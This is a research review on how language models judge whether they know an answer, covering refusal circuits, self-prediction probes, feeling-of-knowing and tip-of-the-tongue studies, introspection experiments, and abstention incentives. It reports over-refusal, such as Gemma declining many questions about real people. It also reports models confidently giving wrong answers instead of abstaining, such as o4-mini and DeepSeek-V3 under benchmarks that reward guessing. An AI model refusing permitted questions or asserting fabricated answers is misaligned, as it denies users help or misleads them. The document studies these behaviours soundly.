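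Kazei concludes that answering is the default in this model, and that refusal needs a specific trigger, apparently a recent date. In support of this, a search through 32,768 features found one that promotes the opening words of a refusal, but no comparable feature that marked wrong answers. However, the features captured only about half of the variation in the model's activations, so the search could have missed a marker for wrong answers.

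Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, and Kazei groups it with Haiku. But its high refusal rate is weak evidence for the same circuit, because the questions also mentioned dates and Llama could have been reacting to the year. A low refusal rate is ambiguous too, because a model with a default refusal would rarely decline if almost any name were enough to suppress it. Suppressing known-answer features in Qwen would be a better test, because a hidden default should then produce refusals.

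Other models also vary widely in how often they decline to answer. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers about Polish people and places from each of four models, 400 of them about invented names. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never declined. Gemma-4-12B declined 62% of the time for invented names and 44% for real ones. Its rate was 52–64% for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% for real cities. This gap between people and cities would fit a circuit like Haiku's, where a general feature for first names helps activate the refusal, but it could equally come from training that made Gemma cautious about biographies.

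Among 42 famous athletes, the ones Gemma refused to describe were mostly those its activations marked as less familiar (AUROC 0.955). Among obscure and invented athletes, the same signal barely predicted which ones it would refuse to describe (AUROC about 0.6). This is roughly what we would expect if recognizing a name suppresses a default refusal, because differences in familiarity should matter little when all the names are too unfamiliar to suppress it.

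An intervention on Gemma 2 2B also failed, like the one on the Jordan prompt. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a feature that was active on 88% of questions about invented things and on none about real ones. Amplifying it by up to fifty times did not change how often the model refused. The feature is in layer 22 of 26, which may be too late to affect the decision. The unknown-name feature that Ferrando and colleagues used came from an earlier layer.

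There is better evidence that many kinds of question feed into a common mechanism for declining. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared Qwen3-4B's activations on 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they named something real or fictional. Adding the average difference in the middle layers made the model abstain more on new questions, and subtracting that difference made the model abstain less. The same direction also affected refusals of ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Haiku's "can't answer" features are similarly broad, since they are active both when the assistant lacks information and when it disputes a premise. But the Qwen experiments do not show whether that model's mechanism is on by default.

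The order of events may also differ between models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that in ten open models, the components that promote an answer act early, while those that promote abstention act later and often too weakly to change the outcome.

Kazei suggests that fine-tuning determines which response is the default. Meta trained Llama 3 on generated refusals to questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly. The technical report on Qwen3 describes no similar training. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data. To test it, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model with and without such refusals and check whether the chat format activates "can't answer" features only in the copies trained to refuse.

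## Signals a model forms about whether it can answer a particular question

Features that activate at a name cannot show whether a model can answer the particular question, because the model has not yet processed the rest of the question. Any signal that can show this has to appear later, at the end of the prompt or after the answer. Researchers have looked for one by training models to predict their own success, probing their activations, and asking them directly.

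### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They first sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, they put the question into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then added an output that gives the estimate at the last token of the question, and trained the whole model along with it. P(IK) resembles a feeling of knowing in that the model estimates it before giving any answer.

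The table shows the AUROC for two versions of their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. One version trained only on trivia, and the other on the first four tasks in the table.

| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

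Training on trivia alone helped the model rank other kinds of questions, but its calibration on them was often poor. The model was mostly underconfident and gave low estimates for nearly all the story completions.

P(IK) also depends on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had used only questions without added context. Correct hints for maths problems raised P(IK) too. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

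### Finding a signal that is already there

Training for P(IK) changes the model, so it can't show that the original model had such a signal. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in existing chat models. They took questions that the chat version of Gemma 2B had answered, rightly or wrongly, and recorded its activations at a token between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. For each type of name, they scored each sparse-autoencoder feature by comparing its average activation before right answers with its average before wrong ones, relative to how much the activations varied. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the types was highest, as they had for the entity-recognition features.

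The chosen feature, in layer 13 of 18, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on ordinary text about the unknown or undisclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation, so "uncertainty" is a reasonable label. But this is evidence only about monitoring, because the researchers had removed every question the model declined. Whenever the feature was active before an error, the model had answered anyway.

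Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a simpler method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of trivia questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the rest, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, w. If h is the activation for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages, the question's score is

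score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

On new trivia questions, this score had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the model. It also worked on questions about which country a city is in (0.73–0.88) and when a notable person was born (0.68–0.83). It was much worse on maths word problems (0.50–0.60). The score's accuracy levelled off around the middle layers. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. The questions that got this reply tended to have even lower scores than the ones the models got wrong.

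The failure on word problems makes sense because success depends on steps the model has not yet taken. A linear probe may also miss some of the information. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before the reply to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, would succeed when set to reason at length. A small neural network predicted this better than a linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.64.

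A researcher can also ask the model directly. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked models to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether they could answer a question accurately, and measured the probability of "Yes" without generating a reply. They calculated this probability from the activations at each layer and at the last few tokens, then took a weighted average. The weights are proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance in layers or tokens from the end, so one step back counts 37% as much as the final position and two steps back counts 2% as much.

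The method's AUROC, averaged over two sets of factual questions and one of maths problems, was 0.60 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.64 for one with 8 billion and 0.67 for one with 14 billion. Using the final vector alone gave 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61. The method's main advantage is speed. On maths problems, it took the largest model 0.3 seconds per question and had an AUROC of 0.67, while calculating the probability of a full written answer took 25 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.69.

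Models' statements seem to omit much of the information in their activations. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked their six models for a percentage confidence, the AUROC on trivia was only 0.50–0.64. Ferrando and colleagues also found that Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when asked if it was sure it knew a name, even for names it could recall nothing about. Steering with the unknown-name feature made "yes" less likely for known names, so name recognition has at least some influence on the explicit judgment.

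### Self-knowledge or the difficulty of the question

A probe can predict a model's success without detecting anything about that model, because some questions are hard for every model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on a numerical summary of each question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The classifier had no access to the activations of the model whose success it predicted, yet on trivia it did better than the internal direction for five of the six models. On the other factual questions, the internal direction was nearly always better. The classifier had probably learned which sorts of trivia question are hard, which helped little on questions about cities or birth years.

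Kadavath and colleagues tested for self-knowledge more directly. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data for P(IK), then looked at the 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly and the 826 that only model B did.

| | Only A was right | Only B was right |
|---|---|---|
| A's mean P(IK) | 46% | 41% |
| B's mean P(IK) | 41% | 48% |

Each model gave higher P(IK) estimates to the group of questions it could answer, though the differences were only 5 to 7 points. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given the higher estimates to the same group.

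Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the same idea to probes. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on the activations of Gemma and Qwen models given the same question. Across all questions, probes trained on a model's own activations did little or no better than those trained on another model's. But the models' success or failure matched on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is also a good sign that Llama will.

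Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. For factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. They still had no advantage for maths.

This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of using a model's own activations. On these questions Llama succeeds exactly where Gemma fails, so any sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed makes the prediction for Llama worse. But that effect requires Gemma's activations to contain information specific to Gemma's success. The test is therefore good evidence that models have some information about their own factual knowledge, but not of how much they have.

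### Where in the model the judgment appears

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* examines the yes-or-no judgment itself. Its answerability score is

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" a probability of 0.1, J is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. The probabilities of other words don't affect J.

The paper located the judgment with causal tracing, which works as follows:

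1. Ask the model whether it can answer a question, and record its activations.
2. Ask again, but corrupt the tokens that name the question's subject.
3. Restore the original activations at one layer and position, and measure how far the original judgment returns.
4. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoration worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 under six wordings of the request. Earlier tracing of GPT models had placed factual associations about a third of the way through. The paper concludes that the judgment is about the model's knowledge and is separate from recall.

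The depth alone is weak evidence for this. The late effect occurs mainly at the tokens after the question, where the model is about to output "yes" or "no". Restoring activations near the output tends to recover whatever the output was, so a late peak might appear for many kinds of reply. Restoring activations at the question's tokens had most of its effect in the early and middle layers. A better comparison would trace the judgment and the factual answer at the same positions in the same model.

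The paper also reports evidence that does not depend on tracing. Training a model on new facts mainly changed its early and middle layers, while training it to judge answerability mainly changed the late layers. Learning new facts also often made the judgments less accurate, which suggests that knowing facts and judging answerability are at least partly separate.

### Consistent errors, related words and reasoning

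Koriat found that recalling wrong fragments of an answer can strengthen a person's feeling of knowing it. To look for similar effects, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* used a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra weights trained to predict whether the model's answers were correct. The results below therefore describe judgments produced with this training, not those of the original model.

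In the closest test of Koriat's account, the model answered each of 5,000 trivia questions 16 times. It got 1,149 of them wrong every time. The paper grouped these questions by consistency, the share of the 16 answers that matched the most common one.

| Consistency | Questions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 840 | 0.41 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 178 | 0.49 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 71 | 0.57 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 29 | 0.59 |
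| 0.8–1.0 | 31 | 0.81 |

The model never answered any of these questions correctly, so the rise can't come from a difference in accuracy. The relationship is fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.24, and only 31 questions are in the top group. Still, a system that answered whenever the score was above 0.5 would tend to give the errors the model makes most consistently.

This test measured how far the answers agree, whereas the accessibility effect Koriat described depends on how much comes to mind. On Koriat's deceptive questions, people's judgments were the same whether a question had drawn a few different wrong answers or many, although that was disagreement between people, not within one person. The test's result also fits a version of trace access in which the monitor detects any stored answer, including a false one.

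A second test added short texts before 1,460 questions, excluding any text that contained the correct answer.

| Text added | Mean score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 44% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 40% |

The score was 0.49 higher with related words than with unrelated ones, but most of the gap came from unrelated words lowering the score. Related words raised it by less than 0.08, and they made the model more accurate, so the increase was partly justified. Unrelated words did not reduce accuracy, so the judgment channel may simply respond badly to odd prompts.

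The incorrect sentences are better evidence for Koriat's account than the correct ones, because they raised the score more even though accuracy fell slightly. A monitor that detected only whether the right answer was stored should not respond this way.

Training could have produced these effects. Answers that a model gives consistently are more likely to be right, so training a channel to predict correctness would encourage it to use consistency as a cue. The original model was not given the same tests, so, as the paper acknowledges, the results don't show whether training created the sensitivity or preserved it.

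In the last test, the model saw increasing amounts of its own reasoning on maths problems. The AUROC rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.66 with a quarter of the reasoning, 0.67 with half, 0.74 with three-quarters and 0.91 with all of it. The difference in mean score between problems it solved and problems it didn't grew from 0.05 to 0.32. This fits the idea that the judgment uses whatever information is available. However, the largest improvement came with the final quarter, when the model would usually have reached its answer. By then it may have been checking a solution, which is easier than predicting whether it could find one.

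### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer it has already given. Their prompt consisted of a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating, and it ended in a colon. The model might work out its confidence at the colon, when it has to reply, or it might assess the answer at the line break, before it processes the request, and retrieve that assessment later.

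The experiments favour the second explanation. Steering the activations at the line break towards high or low confidence changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering at the colon worked best in later layers (30–35), and steering one token after the line break had no effect. Copying the line-break activations from a question answered with low confidence to one answered with high confidence lowered the second question's rating, but copying them between two questions answered with high confidence did not.

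They then used a shorter prompt and blocked attention between particular tokens. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Most ratings still didn't change, so the model probably gets the same information in other ways too, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge. Their edits kept the activations within the range of natural variation, which makes the results more convincing than those from very large steering vectors.

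Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's assessment at the line break reflects how well the answer fits the question, not simply how probable the answer's tokens were. Token probability is roughly a model's equivalent of how easily an answer comes to a person's mind. Six measures of it together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which help determine its first token, had no effect on the rating.

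That evaluation may be richer than token probability, but it was not more accurate. The stated ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Some of the extra variation in ratings must therefore come from something other than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that it reflects the model's commitment to its answer.

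### Accessibility, trace access or neither

The stated confidence that Kumaran and colleagues studied depends on an answer the model has already given, so it corresponds to what Nelson and Narens call confidence, not to a feeling of knowing.

The trained yes-or-no score is closest to accessibility. It rises with relevant information even when that information is false, and it becomes more accurate as the model's reasoning provides more information. We lack an experiment that varies how much the model could retrieve while keeping the question equally familiar, as Koriat and Levy-Sadot did by asking about composers and choreographers. Without one, cue familiarity could explain the effect of related words.

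Probes are harder to classify because Hart and Koriat disagreed about what a person's own monitor uses, while a probe is a monitor that researchers build and train to use anything that predicts success. Even if a probe detected the stored answer directly, that would not show that the model itself detects it directly.

Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage for a model's own activations, which is the best evidence for something like trace access. The advantage appears in the early to middle layers and grows with depth, as might be expected if the model is starting to retrieve the answer. People's own judgments have a similar advantage over the group's average. Koriat's explanation, that different fragments come to mind for each person, applies equally well to models, since two models trained on different text will recognize different names and begin to retrieve different candidate answers,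 some of them wrong.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* finds that internal states mainly reflect recall, whether or not the recalled answer is true, which also favours Koriat's explanation. To test this explanation, researchers could compare questions a model always answers correctly with questions to which it always gives the same wrong answer, keeping the subjects equally familiar across the two sets. If a probe trained on other questions scored both sets equally, it would be detecting that an answer is available, and a system that used it to decide when to abstain would fail to catch the wrong answers the model gives consistently.

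## Words a model has stored but cannot produce, and what its self-reports miss

An answer can be in memory even when it cannot be recalled. People notice this most when a word is on the tip of their tongue. They cannot recall it, but they are sure they know it and feel that they are about to remember it. A feeling of knowing can occur without this sense that recall is close. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that people have tip-of-the-tongue experiences about once a week and recall the word during about half of them.

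Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, induced these states by reading the definitions of 49 rare words to 56 students. The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states, and in 233 of them the researchers could identify the word the student was looking for. Students guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. Those searching for "sextant" also thought of words that sounded like it, such as "secant" and "sextet", and of words with related meanings, such as "compass". Across all the targets, 49% of the similar-sounding words began with the right letter, compared with 8% of the words with related meanings. The students evidently knew something about the form of the missing word that they could not have inferred from its definition.

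Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) gave the standard description of this kind of failure in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. They played lists of words to 929 high-school students, naming a category before each word or group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students recalled about 35 words if they saw the category names again during the test and about 16 if they did not. Both groups had learned the list in the same way, so the second group must have stored many words that they could not recall. Tulving and Pearlstone call such words available but not accessible. By "accessible" they mean that a person can retrieve a particular word with the cues they have, whereas Koriat uses "accessibility" to mean the amount of information that comes to mind, right or wrong.

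### Naming words from definitions

*Knowing Without Naming* looked for the same gap in six open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. The researchers paraphrased dictionary definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words so that the models could not simply match an entry from their training data.

Each model had 21 attempts at each word. In one it always selected the most probable token, and in the other 20 it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. A word counted as a failure only if no acceptable answer appeared in any attempt. This rule will still count some words as failures that the model can occasionally produce. A word with a 10% chance of appearing in each sample has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never appearing in 20 samples.

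The models failed to name 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. They then had to pick each word from four options, shown in four different orders, and passed if they chose correctly at least three times. They passed on 89% of the English words they had failed to name and 78% of the Chinese ones.

These figures overstate how many of the missing words the models had stored, because a model can pass by choosing the option that best fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong word that fitted the definition fairly well, the four models consistently chose it 28–41% of the time. The main evidence therefore comes from a test that offers no options.

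### Giving the model a first letter

One definition described the belief that countries should manage their foreign relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but it picked "unilateralism" out of the four options in every order. When the researchers told it the word begins with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never did so in 20 new samples without the hint, or when the hint gave a wrong letter.

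The researchers repeated this test on 5,178 failures across the six models, giving the first letter of English words and the first character of Chinese ones. The table shows how often a model produced the word at least once.

| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

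The retry is the right baseline because some of the original failures were bad luck. The correct hint recovered about 50 percentage points more of the English words than the retry did, and about 30 points more of the Chinese ones. The English gain was also about 50 points on definitions that human annotators judged to have a unique answer, which suggests that the hint did more than tell the model which of several fitting words the researchers wanted.

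Given the correct first letter, the models also recovered 49% of the English words they had failed to recognize in the multiple-choice test, compared with 63% of those they had recognized. Failing that test is therefore poor evidence that a model has not stored a word.

The effect may be limited to vocabulary. The researchers ran the same test on 300 facts, which were world capitals, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers. Among answers that four models recognized but could not produce, the correct hint recovered only 2.0% and a wrong one 1.3%. Each model failed about 100 items, and 90 of the 300 were multiplications, so most failures may have been in arithmetic, where a first digit helps little. Nobody has yet shown that a first letter would help a model recall a person's birthplace or employer.

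### Retrieval or constrained search

A first letter could help by reactivating a stored word, as a cue seems to do for people. It could also help by eliminating the word's competitors. Suppose the model gives "isolationism" a probability of 98%, "unilateralism" 1%, and all other words beginning with "u" 0.1% between them. "Unilateralism" then has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of never appearing in 20 samples. If the model uses the hint to restrict itself to words beginning with "u", the probability becomes

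P(unilateralism | begins with u) = 1% / (1% + 0.1%) ≈ 91%

In this account, called constrained search, the word was already a weak candidate, and the hint removed the stronger ones. A wrong letter would rule out the correct answer, which explains why wrong hints reduced success. Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, tested people with cues that resembled the missing word in sound or meaning. *Knowing Without Naming* notes that misleading cues interfere less in human studies of this kind. However, a cue word with a misleading sound rules out fewer words than an explicit false statement about the first letter.

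The researchers ran two controls. In the first, they gave four of the models definitions paired with the first letter or character of an invented word. The models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. In the second, the researchers gave the first letter of a decoy, a real but wrong word. The models produced the decoy for 14–21% of the English definitions, compared with 53–73% for the true answer on the same definitions.

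Both results fit retrieval, but constrained search predicts them too. A model searching its vocabulary for a real word will not find an invented one, and it will find a decoy less often than the true answer because the decoy fits the definition less well. A better comparison uses decoys that fit about as well as the true answer. In English, the models still produced the true answer more often than the decoy (62% compared with 33%), which favours retrieval. But the English result comes from only 44 definitions, the difference could be from 8 to 48 points, and in Chinese there was almost no difference.

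Tulving and Pearlstone faced a similar objection, since students who saw "weapons" could have guessed "bomb". They estimated how much guessing could add on a list of 24 words in six categories. Students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average. If those had all been guesses, about 0.16 words would have been correct, but the students got 1.7 more correct. The same correction is not possible for the models, because an answer is much easier to guess from its definition than "bomb" is from "weapons".

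On either account the model had stored the word and some connection to its meaning, so an "I don't know" would be premature. Giving the model the word's first letter helps, but a user who needs the word cannot supply it. More computation also helps. Asking the models to reason step by step recovered 31 percentage points more of the English words than a retry with the same number of samples, but only 6 points more of the Chinese words. A system that abstained whenever its first attempts failed would miss many words it could have produced.

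### What the models report

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state know they are in one. To see whether models could report a similar state, the researchers told them to reply "TOT" if they felt they knew a word but could not retrieve it, and "DK" if they did not know it. If these reports reflect what a model has stored, it should reply "TOT" more often for words it can recognize.

In a new conversation, a model's self-report may be about a different word. One model could produce "adventure" from its definition, but when asked for the first letter it answered "E", apparently because it had retrieved "escapade". The researchers therefore also asked for the self-report immediately after rejecting the model's wrong answer. In the "unilateralism" case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" again in the new conversation, and after the rejection it replied that it did not know the word.

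After a rejection, the odds of a "TOT" report were 1.06 times as high for recognized words as for unrecognized ones, with an uncertainty range of 0.75 to 1.50. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. Even at 1.50, a model might report "TOT" for 75% of recognized words and 67% of unrecognized ones (odds of 3 and 2), which would make the reports nearly useless for telling the two kinds of failure apart.

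How often a model reports "TOT" seems to depend mainly on its family. In a wider test of 14 models on the 1,503 English words, Gemma 3 27B reported it 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. The number of words a model could recognize but not name varied far less, from 132 to 521.

The researchers also compared signals that might predict whether a model would name a word. The ranges below cover four models in two languages.

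| Signal | Available | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among 20 sampled answers | After 20 answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | After one answer | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe on internal activations | Before an answer | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognize the word | Before an answer | 0.52–0.70 |
| Stated confidence of recognizing the word, 0–100 | Before an answer | 0.50–0.59 |

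The paper concludes that a system should measure the model rather than ask it. The table supports this but makes the difference look larger than it is. The two best signals use answers the model has already produced, and the two available as early as the stated rating are only moderately better than it. The rating also concerns recognition, while the table scores it against naming. Models can recognize most words they fail to name, so even an accurate rating might predict naming poorly. When scored against recognition, the ratings were still close to chance (0.48–0.56), but there were few unrecognized words to test them on, and none of the other signals reliably distinguished the two kinds of failure either.

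The probe may also mostly be detecting how hard a word is for any model, as with the trivia questions in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study. The other five models' average failure rate on a word predicted whether a given model would fail on it with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, well above that of the probe on the model's own activations.

### Do models' reports draw on their internal states?

The failure of the "TOT" reports is evidence in a wider dispute over whether models can introspect. The best-known evidence that they can is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. In some trials he injected one by adding a vector for a concept, such as text in capitals, to those activations.

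When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The production models he tested never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The models often reported an injection before writing anything about the concept, so in those cases they could not have inferred it from their own output.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to memory. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to produce it. The model usually reported that the word was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations preceding the word, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activations when judging whether it intended an output. But Lindsey describes these abilities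 as highly unreliable and acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate an internal representation of the model's own state.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but both also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. Having no alternative except to report nothing could explain the mistake, but the models still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a third answer.

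This weakens the claim that models recognize an intervention as an intervention, but a change made only to the activations can still affect what a model reports. Singh and colleagues also could not test the Claude models, which in another of Lindsey's experiments could copy out a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over the same words. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew too long, and that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such a rule from a model that represents its own states. They do not conclude that models lack introspection.

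Earlier work had asked models to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations, and treated success as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues also found that a classifier with access only to the input words predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Similarly, a model could correctly say that it does not know an obscure fact just because the question looks obscure.

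The best reply is to show that a model has information about itself that an outside observer cannot work out. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same information could, though not for long outputs such as stories. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have this privileged access even without special training, but that the ability does not transfer easily between tasks. Singh and colleagues accept that results like Binder's can show privileged access, but object that a model might predict its behaviour by running the same computation it would use to act, without representing that computation.

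Both camps cite Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. Liu and colleagues list it among studies suggesting that models can behave metacognitively, while *Knowing Without Naming* lists it among sceptical ones. Its title is consistent with both readings. Much of the disagreement is over how strictly to define "introspection".

For abstention, whether a model's report is accurate about its memory matters more than whether the report meets the demanding definition. To notice an injected concept, a model must detect something active in it at that moment. A fact the model has learned but is not currently retrieving is stored in its weights and may leave little trace in its activations. A model could therefore pass Lindsey's test and still be unable to report that it knows the word "unilateralism".

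In *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, Huff and Ulakci (2025) had 78 people read confusing sentences such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house", rate how memorable each one was, and later pick out the ones they had seen. People's ratings predicted which sentences they would recognize, but ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not reliably predict this.

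Huff and Ulakci describe this kind of monitoring as uniquely human, which goes beyond the evidence. They acknowledge that the models were predicting other people's memory, while the people were predicting their own. The estimates were also imprecise. When the preceding sentence fitted the context, the slope relating ratings to recognition was 0.17 for people and 0.05 for GPT-4o, but the interval for GPT-4o ran from −0.16 to 0.25, which includes the human slope. *Knowing Without Naming* makes the more relevant comparison, between each model's ratings and its own performance. But it tested no people, so we don't know how well people would judge their own memory for the same rare words.

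## Why a model can carry a signal of ignorance and still answer

A person who thinks of an answer still has to decide whether to give it. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) applies the distinction between monitoring and control to this decision. People monitor by judging how likely their best answer is to be right, and they exercise control by giving it only if that likelihood exceeds a criterion. The criterion depends on how serious an error would be, so a witness in court should set it higher than someone at a pub quiz.

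A language model could answer when it should abstain because its information about its own ignorance is poor, because its criterion for answering is too low, or because the information doesn't affect its decision.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the probability that the candidate is right, answering earns on average

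p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 points, people should answer only if they are more than 75% likely to be right. *No Special K!* (2007) studied the same decision with questions from the SAT, a US college-entrance exam, and varied the penalty. In the low-incentive condition, people lost a quarter of a point for each error, so the threshold was 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which is the chance of guessing right among five options.

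Suppose someone has a candidate answer to each of ten questions. Four candidates are 90% likely to be right, three are 60% likely and three are 20% likely. If the person knows these probabilities, the rule gives these results:

| Penalty | Threshold | Answers given | Expected right answers | Output-bound accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 6.0 | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 7 | 5.4 | 77% |
| 3 | 75% | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |

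A higher criterion makes the reported answers more accurate but also excludes some right ones. If the person could not tell good answers from bad and thought each was 60% likely to be right, no criterion would help. They would answer everything at a penalty of 1 and nothing at a penalty of 3. Koriat and Goldsmith likewise found that the gain in accuracy and the loss in quantity depend on the incentive to be accurate and on how well people monitor their memory.

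People can also give a vaguer answer. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the account to this choice, which they call control over "grain size". Someone unsure of a birthday can say "in autumn", which is more likely to be right than an exact date.

In people, a change in monitoring does affect the decision to answer. In *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*, Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues had students rate words for pleasantness and then learn word pairs, half of which began with a word they had just rated. In a later test with three options, students could also reply "don't know". Across the first three experiments, they did so for 24–33% of the pairs that began with a rated word and 30–37% of the others. Rating a word beforehand makes it more familiar but does not improve recognition, so the students had probably become more willing to answer without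 knowing more. Their answers were about equally accurate for both kinds of pair.

### Tests that reward guessing

A test that only counts right answers has no penalty for wrong ones, so a guess is worth making however low the model's confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models work this way, and that developers who optimize for them end up with models that guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On such a test, a random date would score 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" would score nothing.

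*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick o4-mini, even though it hallucinates more.

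They then tested whether a different scoring rule would favour a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. In one condition, the researchers counted right answers and the prompt did not mention scoring. In another, they deducted the equivalent of one point for each error and the prompt explained the scoring.

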